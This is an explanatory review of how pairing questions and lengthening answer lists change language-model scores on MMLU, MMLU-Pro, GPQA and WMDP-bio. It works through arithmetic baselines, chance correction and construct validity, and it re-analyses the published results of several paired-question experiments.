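# Paired questions and longer answer lists as tests of what multiple-choice benchmarks measure in language models

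## What a multiple-choice score measures and two ways of rewriting the question

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions, each with a list of possible answers, that researchers use to compare large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). A model's score depends on the form of the questions as well as on what the model knows, though people usually read it as a measure of knowledge. When researchers ask the same questions two at a time, or add more wrong answers to each list, scores fall even though the model needs the same facts. It isn't clear how much of that fall is related to knowledge.

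An item is a question together with its list of options. One option is the right answer and the others are distractors, which are wrong answers plausible enough to catch someone who has misunderstood the material (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*). Accuracy is the share of items on which the model picks the right option. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than chance.

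A model's score depends partly on how its answers are extracted. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of A, B, C and D the model rated most likely to come next as its choice. This method always produces an answer. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead let the model write out its reasoning, then used a script to search the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If that search and a backup search both failed, the script picked an option at random. A correct answer in wording that neither search recognized was therefore scored as a random guess.

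### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on rewritten questions comes from four benchmarks. MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including many practice exams. In 2020, the strongest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

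MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. Wang and colleagues removed the MMLU items that most of a group of small models could answer, added college-level science problems, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra distractors. Questions have up to ten options, and 83% have all ten. Writing plausible wrong answers risks producing correct ones. Among the items taken from MMLU alone, the expert review recorded 1,953 cases of a supposed distractor that was a correct answer.

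GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote them so that a web search would not help much. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after more than half an hour each with unrestricted web access. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

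WMDP-bio is the biology part of a benchmark used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 four-option questions in it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose questions that border on dangerous knowledge without revealing it. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user, while a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score fails if the model does badly only because the format is awkward.

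### Saturation, and why people rewrite old items

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation as the point where the best models' scores are near the benchmark's ceiling and no longer differ by more than measurement noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined.

On September 1, 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard had scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third is about one and a half questions out of 198. The sampling error on a single score of 95% with that many questions is about 1.5 percentage points, twice the gap, so the order of the three is very weak evidence of which model is better. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases. Top scores on MMLU bunched together earlier. Wang and colleagues reported that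 GPT-4o beat GPT-4-Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. By 2026 MMLU-Pro was getting crowded too, with leading models above 87%, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may cluster at the top of a valid benchmark because they have mastered the task. A model that answers every question correctly can also score below 100%, because some items have a wrong answer in the key.

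Writing harder questions is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop. A short script can rewrite old items instead. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) found that pairing questions and adding distractors each lowered scores, and they proposed rewriting as a cheap way to make old benchmarks useful again. Rewriting also lets researchers compare, item by item, how the same model handles the same fact in two formats, which a fresh set of questions does not allow. The drawback is that old items may already be in the models' training data. Reuse is still common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took data from existing ones.

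### Two items in four forms

Here are two invented items in their original form. The model sees them in separate prompts.

```
Which of these planets has the shortest day?
0 - Mars
1 - Neptune
2 - Jupiter
3 - Venus
Reply only with "ANSWER: " and one digit.
```

```
Which of these organs produces insulin?
0 - Liver
1 - Pancreas
2 - Spleen
3 - Kidney
Reply only with "ANSWER: " and one digit.
```

The right answers are 2 and 1. Any rewriting that puts both items in one prompt and asks for both answers in one reply is a paired-question encoding. In the two-digit format, which follows the main format of Ivanov and Volkov, each item keeps its own options:

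```
Answer both questions. Reply only with "ANSWER: " and a
two-digit number: first digit for question one, second
digit for question two. Do not explain.
```

Which of these planets has the shortest day?
0 - Mars
1 - Neptune
2 - Jupiter
3 - Venus

Which of these organs produces insulin?
0 - Liver
1 - Pancreas
2 - Spleen
3 - Kidney
```

The right reply is now "ANSWER: 21". The combined-option format replaces the two lists with a single list of every possible pair of answers. Four options times four options makes 16:

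```
1 - Which of these planets has the shortest day?
2 - Which of these organs produces insulin?

A) 1 - Mars     2 - Liver
B) 1 - Mars     2 - Pancreas
C) 1 - Mars     2 - Spleen
D) 1 - Mars     2 - Kidney
E) 1 - Neptune  2 - Liver
F) 1 - Neptune  2 - Pancreas
G) 1 - Neptune  2 - Spleen
H) 1 - Neptune  2 - Kidney
I) 1 - Jupiter  2 - Liver
J) 1 - Jupiter  2 - Pancreas
K) 1 - Jupiter  2 - Spleen
L) 1 - Jupiter  2 - Kidney
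M) 1 - Venus    2 - Liver
N) 1 - Venus    2 - Pancreas
O) 1 - Venus    2 - Spleen
P) 1 - Venus    2 - Kidney
Reply only with "ANSWER: " and one letter.
```

The right reply is J. Six of the 15 wrong options are half right, and the format gives no credit for them.

An expanded-option encoding leaves the items separate and adds distractors. Ivanov and Volkov used names of cities and shuffled the whole list, because models tend to favour certain positions. With six cities each, the two items become:

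```
Which of these planets has the shortest day?
0 - Lisbon
1 - Venus
2 - Nairobi
3 - Hanoi
4 - Jupiter
5 - Oslo
6 - Mars
7 - Lima
8 - Toronto
9 - Neptune
Reply only with "ANSWER: " and one digit.
```

```
Which of these organs produces insulin?
0 - Kidney
1 - Toronto
2 - Lima
3 - Liver
4 - Hanoi
5 - Spleen
6 - Oslo
7 - Nairobi
8 - Pancreas
9 - Lisbon
Reply only with "ANSWER: " and one digit.
```

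The right answers are 4 and 8. City names avoid the problem that MMLU-Pro's reviewers ran into, because no city is accidentally a correct answer. But they are very weak distractors, because someone who knows nothing about insulin can still rule out cities like Oslo, which are not organs, and choose among the original four options.

### What a right answer can come from

Suppose a model picks "Pancreas" in the original item. It could have got there in several ways:

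- It recalls that the pancreas makes insulin.
- It reasons its way there, perhaps from the fact that patients who lose their pancreas become diabetic.
- It works by elimination: the liver makes bile, the kidney makes urine, the spleen filters blood, and one organ is left.
- It guesses, and is lucky one time in four.
- It remembers the item itself, because a copy of the test was in its training data. (This can't happen with an item somebody has just invented, but it can with a published one.)

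Accuracy counts all of these the same, and it is hard to establish how common each is on a real benchmark. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to 14,042 MMLU items and concluded that the total score mainly reflects fact retrieval. Their data support a weaker conclusion. They use science and mathematics subjects as a rough proxy for reasoning and the other subjects as a proxy for retrieval, and find that overall rank follows the non-science score more closely, even at equal test length. But they also estimate that the two abilities correlate at 0.965 across models, which makes them hard to separate. More direct evidence comes from written reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. Wang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19% but did not help models on MMLU, as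 one would expect if most MMLU items require little beyond knowing a fact.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested for memorised items by hiding one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU items, telling six models which answer was correct, and asking for the hidden text. The models reproduced the wrong option word for word in 14.2% of cases on average. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series, so the true rate of memorisation is probably lower, though it is unlikely to be zero.

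### What a wrong answer under a new format can come from

Suppose the model gets both original items right and then fails on the pair. Rewriting the question doesn't remove facts from the model, so missing knowledge can explain the failure only if a correct answer to an original item came from something other than knowledge, such as a lucky guess or a memorised item that the rewriting made unrecognisable.

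The rival explanation is that the model failed at decoding, which here means working out what an unusual format requires and putting the chosen answers into that form. A model that can answer both questions but swaps the digits replies "12", which the scoring script interprets as Neptune and spleen and counts as two errors. A model that can answer both but numbers the options from 1 instead of 0 replies "32" and also gets no credit.

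The rewrites also change the odds of guessing correctly. A model that guesses at random is right one time in four on a single item, one time in 16 on the pair, and one time in ten on a list of ten options (still one in four if it rules out the cities). The scoring may be stricter too. If the model replies "20", meaning Jupiter and liver, it gets half credit when the questions are marked separately and zero when both answers must be right. The script that reads the reply can also reject a correct answer because the model added an explanation.

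Script failures of this kind can be hard to spot. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on unaltered MMLU questions, barely above chance and far below much smaller models. They attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that their script often failed to find the answer in R1's replies, which would also explain R1's score of zero on both tests that required an exact match.

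A model may also have learned the fact and be able to handle the format, yet retrieve the fact less reliably when it has to look up two things at once. This possibility doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Ivanov and Volkov lean towards it when they call models' recall "brittle".

So a fall from, say, 85% to 60% could result from almost any mixture of missing knowledge, unreliable recall, failed decoding, fewer lucky guesses and stricter scoring. The central question about these rewritten benchmarks is how to tell these causes apart.

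### Construct validity

Educational testing has long had terms for this problem. Knowledge is a construct, a quality that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure a person's height (the comparison comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence for it. They also warn that strict output formats can be a challenge in themselves, and recommend testing format skills separately.

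The psychologist Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes how scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant difficulty makes some scores too low, as when a science exam requires so much reading that poor readers fail it despite knowing the science. Irrelevant easiness makes some scores too high, as when the wording gives the answer away or a test-taker has seen the material before. Both can affect the same benchmark. Lucky guesses and memorised items raise the original score, and trouble decoding the new format lowers the rewritten one, so the original score should not be assumed to be the accurate one.

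Messick also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. Someone testing whether a model can handle two requests at once can reasonably count decoding as part of the skill, but it is noise to someone measuring how much biology the model has learned. A format that took five points from every model would not change the ranking. But Ivanov and Volkov found that smaller models lost more than larger ones on paired WMDP-bio questions, so the rewritten test could separate models again by measuring how well they handle two-digit replies.

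## How much accuracy should fall by arithmetic alone

Interpreting a lower score on rewritten questions requires knowing what a model with unchanged knowledge and no trouble with the new format would score. This is easy to calculate for pairs, but for longer lists it depends on why the model makes mistakes, and two simple assumptions about that lead to very different predictions.

### Pairs of questions

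Suppose a model answers a share p of single questions correctly. The questions are then paired at random, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are. Each answer is right with probability p, so the expected joint score, called the product baseline, is p × p, or p². A model that scores 85% on single questions should score about 72% on pairs, and a model that scores 50% should score 25%.

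The relative drop is (p − p²)/p = 1 − p, so the 85% model loses 15% of its score and the 50% model loses half. A chart of relative drops in joint scores will therefore make weaker models look more fragile, even if pairing does not make them less accurate on individual questions. Ivanov and Volkov plot relative drops but did not compare their paired scores with this baseline. Arithmetic alone should not change the per-question score.

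Multiplying probabilities requires the two events to be independent, which shuffling the items mostly ensures. Even if a model always gets the same 85% of items right and the same 15% wrong, it gets a randomly chosen partner for any item right about 85% of the time. On a large benchmark, the joint score varies little from one shuffle to another. WMDP-bio's 1,273 items make 636 pairs, and for a model at 85%, a reshuffle typically moves the joint score by about half a point. Shuffling can't guarantee that the model treats each question as if the other weren't there, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

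The joint score also has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the two answers being independent. A model at 85% gets 15% of the first questions wrong and 15% of the second questions wrong. The joint score is lowest when these errors never fall in the same pair, which leaves 30% of pairs with an error and 70% correct. In general, if accuracy on each question is p, the joint score is at least 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for any number of steps with different success rates, the chance that all of them succeed is at least one minus the sum of the failure rates and at most the lowest success rate.

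If a model keeps its 85% accuracy on single questions when they are paired, it must get both answers right in at least 70% of pairs. A score clearly below 70% therefore means that its accuracy on individual questions fell. Conversely, if the joint score is J, per-question accuracy inside the pairs was at most (1 + J)/2, so a model with a joint score of 60% got no more than 80% of the individual questions right. The minimum joint score drops to zero at 50% accuracy on single questions, so the bound is useless for weak models.

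The expected score can also depend on how the researchers pair the questions. Suppose a model always answers the easy half of a benchmark correctly and gets the hard half right 70% of the time, for an average of 85%.

- With random pairs, the expected joint score is 72.25%.
- With easy items paired together and hard items paired together, half the pairs succeed always and half succeed 49% of the time, which gives 74.5%.
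- With every easy item paired with a hard one, the joint score is 70%, exactly the lower bound.

Pairing items of similar difficulty raises the joint score because it concentrates the errors in fewer pairs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of systems with several components, gives the general result that the probability of two components both succeeding equals the product of their separate success probabilities plus the covariance of their successes. A script that pairs neighbouring items in a benchmark sorted by subject would probably raise the joint score in this way, since models score lower on some subjects than on others.

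### Lucky guesses

The odds of guessing a whole pair, 1 in 16 with four-option items, shrink to 1 in 100 with ten-option items. Because the floor differs between formats, it is common to rescale scores so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of possible answers, which is 16 for a pair of four-option items. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual arts, uses this formula because its questions have lists of different lengths. *STEER-ME* (2025), which tests microeconomic reasoning, uses an older rule from exam marking: one point for each right answer, minus 1/(n − 1) for each wrong one. At accuracy a, this rule gives an average score of a − (1 − a)/(n − 1), which simplifies to the formula above.

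Chance correction doesn't remove the arithmetic fall from pairing. A score of 85% on four-option questions becomes 0.80 after correction, while the expected 72.25% on pairs becomes 0.70. The fall remains because guessing contributes little to the joint score. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, which gives it 85% on single questions. It answers both questions without guessing in 64% of pairs, answers one and correctly guesses the other in 8%, and guesses both correctly in 0.25%, for a total of 72.25%. Most of the fall occurs because the share answered without guessing drops from 80% of single questions to 64% of pairs.

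### When the model fails to decode the format

Now suppose the model handles the paired format correctly on a share d of the pairs, and that on the rest its reply is no better than a random one. With n options per item:

joint score = d·p² + (1 − d)/n²

Take p = 85%, four options and a decoding rate of 80%. The joint score is 0.8 × 0.7225 + 0.2/16 = 0.59, well below the product baseline of 72% and also below the 70% bound. The model's recall hasn't changed in this example. But a model with perfect decoding and worse recall would get the same score, and so would many mixtures of the two:

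| Decoding rate d | Accuracy per question when decoding works | Joint score | Per-question score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85% | 59% | 73% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 75% |
| 100% | 77% | 59% | 77% |

One joint score is one equation with two unknowns, so it can't determine both d and a change in recall.

As the last column suggests, reporting both joint and per-question scores can partly distinguish decoding failures from unreliable recall. A decoding failure tends to spoil both answers at once, while unreliable recall spoils them one at a time, so the same joint score goes with different per-question scores. This comparison isn't adequate on its own, because only four points separate the extremes and the formula treats failures crudely. Swapping the digits does no harm when the two are equal, about one time in four, while misnumbering the options spoils every answer the model knows.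 A model that stops after the first answer may get half of them. It is safer to measure d directly with a format-only control, a test that keeps the unusual format but supplies the knowledge.

### Longer lists of options

When researchers add distractors and leave the questions separate, the expected fall depends on how a model comes to choose a wrong option.

Model A is that the language model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. If it knows a share k of the answers:

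accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

A score of 85% with four options implies k = 0.80, the same as the chance-corrected accuracy. The predicted score is then 82% with ten options and about 81% with 26, and it never falls below 80% however long the list gets. A guesser who can rule out absurd distractors should lose nothing. For a model at 85%, adding six city names should therefore cause a relative drop of 0–3.5%, compared with the 9–13% that Ivanov and Volkov observed.

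*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, fits this formula to four models' scores on lists of one to ten choices, with an R² of at least 0.94 for each model. This good fit isn't strong evidence for know-or-guess, because there are only five list lengths and every model automatically scores 100% when there is only one choice. Other falling curves would probably fit about as well.

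Partial knowledge is one reason to doubt model A. Suppose a language model knows the answers to 70% of the questions and can rule out two-thirds of the distractors on the rest. With four options, it guesses between the remaining two and scores 70% + 15% = 85%. With ten equally plausible options, it guesses among four and scores 77.5%. Its chance-corrected accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

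Model B drops guessing altogether. Each distractor has a small chance f of fooling the model, and the model is right only if none of them does:

accuracy = (1 − f)^(n − 1)

We can picture the model as giving each option a slightly noisy rating and picking the highest. Each extra distractor is then another chance for a wrong option to be rated highest. With f = 0.5%, accuracy is 98.5% at four options and 61% at 100, though the model knows the same amount in both cases. Correcting for chance barely narrows this gap, because random guessing among 100 options is right only 1% of the time.

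Starting both models from 85% at four options shows how far apart they are:

| Assumption | 4 options | 10 options | 26 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, ruling out absurd distractors | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Model A, guessing among all options | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| Model B, with f = 5.3% | 85% | 61% | 26% |

Model B probably overestimates the fall in accuracy because it uses the same f for every item. If some items are much more confusing than others, errors concentrate on those items and accuracy falls more slowly. Pairing items of similar difficulty raises the joint score for the same reason.

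*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports measurements that fall between the predictions of models A and B. Its tests used lists of 2 to 35 options, four pools of questions, and two models, including Laya, a small program that assigns a probability to each option without writing any text. The log odds of a right answer fell linearly with the log of the number of distractors, with a slope between 0.68 and 0.88. The slope would be at least 1 under model B. Under model A, with k = 0.80, it would be about 0.3 at four options and close to zero at 35. If the measured slopes held for a model that scores 85% with four options, it would score 68–73% with ten. There is no particular reason to expect a large chatbot to have the same slope, but it seems unwise to assume that model A is the correct baseline for plausible distractors.

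The value of f depends heavily on the distractors. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.98% with four options and 98.98% with 100 when the distractors came from lower difficulty levels. Under model B, f is then about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the value in the example above. A strong model can evidently search a list of 100 options with very few mistakes if the wrong ones are easy to reject.

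When a benchmark combines both rewritings, as Ivanov and Volkov's rewritten MMLU does with pairs of ten-option items, their effects on expected accuracy multiply. For a language model that scores 85% on the original questions, the expected joint score is 72% if the added options don't affect its answers, 67% under model A with guessing among all ten options, and 38% under model B.

### Measured scores against the product

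Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, made early use of the product baseline. They took problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, and chained them in twos so that the answer to the first became a number X in the second. Changing a number might make the second problem harder, so they tested each model on three sets of 1,200 examples: the original problems, the altered second problems with X filled in, and the chained pairs. If S1 and S2 are the accuracies on the two sets of single problems and S_comp is the accuracy on the chained pairs, then

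gap = S_comp − S1 × S2

A model with 90% on both single sets should get 81% on the pairs. If it gets 70%, the gap is −11 points.

Most models fell short of the product. Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model from each of four families. The cheap model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large, although its scores on the original problems were similar or only slightly lower. The larger gap can't come from the larger relative drops that weaker models show, because subtracting the product already accounts for those. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved more than 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but fewer than 60% of the chained grade-school ones.

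They also looked for the cause of the gap. Most models did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, so memorised answers don't explain much. Unreadable replies were very rare. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem merely because a second one followed it, and many solved the first but got the second wrong. But having the first problem in the prompt did little harm when the second did not depend on it. Much of the gap in chained problems therefore seems to come from using one answer to find the next. Paired benchmark items don't require this skill, because they are separate factual questions.

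Later work keeps the product but expresses the shortfall in different ways. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, multiply the accuracy p at each step after the first by an extra factor σ, which represents how reliably the model keeps track of earlier results. σ occupies the same place in the formula as the decoding rate d but represents a different skill. *R-Horizon* (2025) multiplies the model's measured success rates on the problems in each chain, so the baseline accounts for differences in difficulty.

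Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose that a good reasoning model's accuracy on two independent questions combined should equal the product of its accuracies on each, a property they call accuracy compositionality. If the separate accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7, accuracy on the combination should be 0.56. They tested this on 250 pairs of maths problems from different subjects in the MATH500 set. For each pair, they measured the deviation as the logarithm of the ratio of composite accuracy to the product. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, report joint scores on the same 250 pairs.

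A ratio of 1 means that arithmetic explains the whole fall. The table below lists the ratios calculated from published scores. For *R-Horizon*, the baseline used here is the average accuracy raised to the fifth power, which only approximates the paper's own problem-by-problem baseline. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition.

| Model and task | Single problems | Product | Observed | Ratio | Source |
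| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, two chained GSM8K problems | 82.8% | 68.5% | 35.1% | 0.51 | Motwani and colleagues |
| Same, after training on chains | 86.0% | 73.9% | 58.5% | 0.79 | Motwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, five chained AIME 2024 problems | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% | 0.96 | *R-Horizon* |
| Same model, five chained AIME 2025 problems | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% | 0.44 | *R-Horizon* |
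| DeepSeek-R1-7B, two unrelated MATH500 problems | 86.8% | 75% | 2.4% | 0.03 | Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |

The two AIME rows show why the baseline is worth computing. In both years, the model scores nearly the same on single problems and much lower on chains of five. Arithmetic alone explains almost all of the drop for 2024, but for 2025 the model solves fewer than half as many chains as the baseline predicts.

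The GSM8K rows suggest that a model can learn σ separately from p. Training on progressively longer chains raised accuracy by only 3 points on single problems but by 23 on chained pairs. Motwani and colleagues use a less careful baseline than Hosseini and colleagues do. They use accuracy on ordinary problems for both steps and don't test the altered problems separately, so some of the shortfall could come from the new numbers making the second problems harder.

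The ratio of 0.03 is implausible as a measure of mathematical ability. In *R-Horizon*, the same 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of chains of eight MATH500 problems, which is much harder than solving two unrelated problems. *R-Horizon* allowed up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, used only problems with whole-number answers, and had another language model extract the answers. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 10,240 tokens for both problems together and left out the chat formatting that these models normally receive. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight models, got only 19.6%. The most likely explanation is some combination of the length limit, the prompt and the marking, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which. A low ratio means that something besides arithmetic lowered accuracy, possibly the test itself.

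When *R-Horizon* removed the links between problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did better than on linked problems but still scored below the product of its accuracies on the individual problems. Answer formatting also caused more trouble as the number of problems grew. A simple script that searched for boxed answers agreed with the model-based extraction 96.8% of the time for two problems and 91.0% for sixteen. The script alone would have counted some of the disagreements as wrong answers.

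For measuring a fall in a benchmark score, the plain ratio is easier to interpret than Zhang and colleagues' logarithmic measure. Their measure is 0 for a model that follows the product exactly, and it ranged from 0.69 to 2.37 across ten models. It adds up absolute deviations, so a composite score above the product counts the same as one below it. Accuracy on each question is estimated from eight attempts, so even a model whose true accuracy matched the product would show some deviation by chance. If all eight attempts fail, the estimated accuracy is zero, which has no logarithm, so the result depends on how the calculation handles such cases.

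The baseline also has to match the way researchers count successes. Liu and colleagues point out that multiplying the success rates on each problem gives the wrong baseline when a model gets several attempts and needs only one success. Suppose a model independently solves each of two problems half the time and gets two attempts. It will solve each problem at least once with probability 0.75, and the product is 0.5625. But both answers have to be right in the same attempt, which will happen at least once with probability 0.4375. The model would seem to fall short of the baseline even if pairing the problems made neither one harder.

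A similar problem complicates *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use the product baseline. On 33–48% of 354 maths problems, depending on the model, six models could solve every tested step alone but never solved the whole problem, even with the steps' answers in the prompt. Removing suspected grading errors lowers this to 24–37%. A step counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded, which is lenient. A model that gets each of three steps right 30% of the time has a 94% chance of passing any one of them, but only a 20% chance of getting all three right together in at least one of eight attempts. Supplying the steps' answers ought to remove most of that difficulty, so the arithmetic can't be the full explanation. However, the separate test didn't include the final step, where the model combines the results, and a model that found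 this step hard would show the same pattern.

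## The paired-question experiments on WMDP-bio, GPQA and MMLU-Pro

Ivanov and Volkov expected pairing not to affect factual recall. They tested eight models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of four companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Mistral's Ministral 8B and Mistral Large. On all three benchmarks, every model scored lower on pairs than on single questions, losing between 1% and 64% of its original score.

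Most of the experiments used the two-digit format. Its prompt forbids explanations, so the model can't work through the first question in writing before turning to the second. This ban probably has little effect on scores for single biology questions, since *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that written reasoning did not substantially improve scores on tests of this kind. The ban probably matters more on MMLU-Pro, where written reasoning helps even with one question at a time.

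The sample prompts in the paper number the options from 1 in one place and from 0 in another. Ten-option questions have to start from 0 to keep every label to a single digit. If the numbering also varied between the actual test prompts, it was another possible source of error for the models.

### Recovering the scores

The drops are hard to read off the charts because several labels appear to be wrong. The main chart's caption says it shows relative drops on all three benchmarks, but its numbers for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are almost certainly the models' original scores. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the main chart shows 56.5%, and an appendix chart shows an absolute drop of 10.0 points. If 56.5% is the original score, the relative drop is 17.7%, which matches the figure in a separate chart about fine-tuning. The same check works for GPT-4o mini to within rounding. The main chart's WMDP-bio numbers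 seem to be absolute drops, while the appendix chart is labeled as showing absolute drops but has relative ones for WMDP-bio and GPQA.

Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have scored 66% on single MMLU-Pro questions, and it lost about a quarter of that score when questions were paired. The main caption instead presents 66% as the share of its score that it lost.

With the labels corrected in this way, dividing the absolute drop by the relative drop gives the original WMDP-bio scores. The table shows each model's score on single questions, its score on pairs in the two-digit format, and the relative drop in brackets.

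| Model | WMDP-bio | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 73 → 50 (32%) | 34 → 26 (23%) | 55 → 20 (64%) |
| GPT-4o | 85 → 78 (9%) | 44 → 35 (21%) | 57 → 47 (18%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77 → 62 (20%) | 31 → 27 (14%) | 48 → 20 (59%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 → 74 (11%) | 47 → 41 (14%) | 59 → 43 (27%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77 → 55 (28%) | 40 → 35 (14%) | 52 → 44 (16%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 → 79 (3%) | 44 → 36 (18%) | 66 → 49 (26%) |
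| Mistral Large | 83 → 82 (1%) | 40 → 35 (14%) | 57 → 37 (35%) |
| Ministral 8B | 61 → 42 (31%) | 28 → 23 (19%) | 29 → 16 (45%) |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. Mistral Large's drop on WMDP-bio is so small that, from rounding alone, its original score could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. The charts are also inconsistent about which of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Ministral 8B lost 28.4% on WMDP-bio and which lost 31.2%. The table follows the appendix, but the values for these two models may be swapped on the other benchmarks too.

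On WMDP-bio, scores fell much more for the smaller model from each company than for the larger one. The pattern also held on MMLU-Pro, except for Google's models, but not on GPQA. MMLU-Pro produced the largest relative drop for six of the eight models. GPT-4o mini kept only about a third of its original score there.

The abstract is too strong in describing pairing, along with added options, as predictably lowering the scores of more capable models. With pairing, Mistral Large lost one point on WMDP-bio, which is about the sampling error of a single score on 1,273 questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost two.

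### Joint or per-question scores

The paper is ambiguous about what counts as a success. According to the text, the model had to select the correct combination of answers, which suggests a joint score. But the caption of the chart comparing the two pairing formats describes the drops as "calculated per individual question".

The conclusions depend heavily on whether the scores are joint or per-question. If they are joint, a model that answers a fraction p of single questions correctly could score as low as 2p − 1 on pairs with no loss of accuracy on individual questions, and no model scored below that minimum on any benchmark. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 73% on single WMDP-bio questions, which gives a minimum of 46%, and it scored 50% on pairs. In that case, the experiments don't prove that pairing made models less accurate on individual questions. If the scores are per-question, the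 product baseline doesn't apply, and the whole drop is a real loss of accuracy.

The results for the two-digit format are strong evidence of per-question scoring. Under joint scoring, a model with unchanged accuracy p should show a relative drop of about 1 − p. On GPQA, the models scored 28–47% on single questions, so they should have lost 53–72% of their original score, but they lost 14–23%. On WMDP-bio, Mistral Large should have lost at least 9% even if its original score was as high as 91%, but it lost 1%.

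GPT-4o's score of 47% on paired MMLU-Pro questions is very unlikely to be a joint score, because it is 15 points above the product. Joint scores could beat the product if a model's errors tended to fall in the same pairs. Ivanov and Volkov may have paired neighbouring questions instead of shuffling them, since one pair printed in their paper consists of two questions about the same family of nerve agents. But grouping by subject has only a small effect. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put MMLU-Pro questions from the same subject into groups of three and had eleven models answer each question separately. The models got all three right only 2–5 percentage points more often than the product of their accuracies predicts (calculated from the published scores).

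It is harder to tell how the combined-option format was scored. The model replies with one letter that stands for two answers, so the obvious way to mark it is all or nothing. A script could also split the chosen option and credit each half separately, as the caption implies. This table compares the relative drops on WMDP-bio in both formats with the drop that arithmetic alone would cause under joint scoring.

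| Model | Expected if joint | Two-digit | Combined-option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 31.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 2.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 39% | 31.2% | 20.6% |

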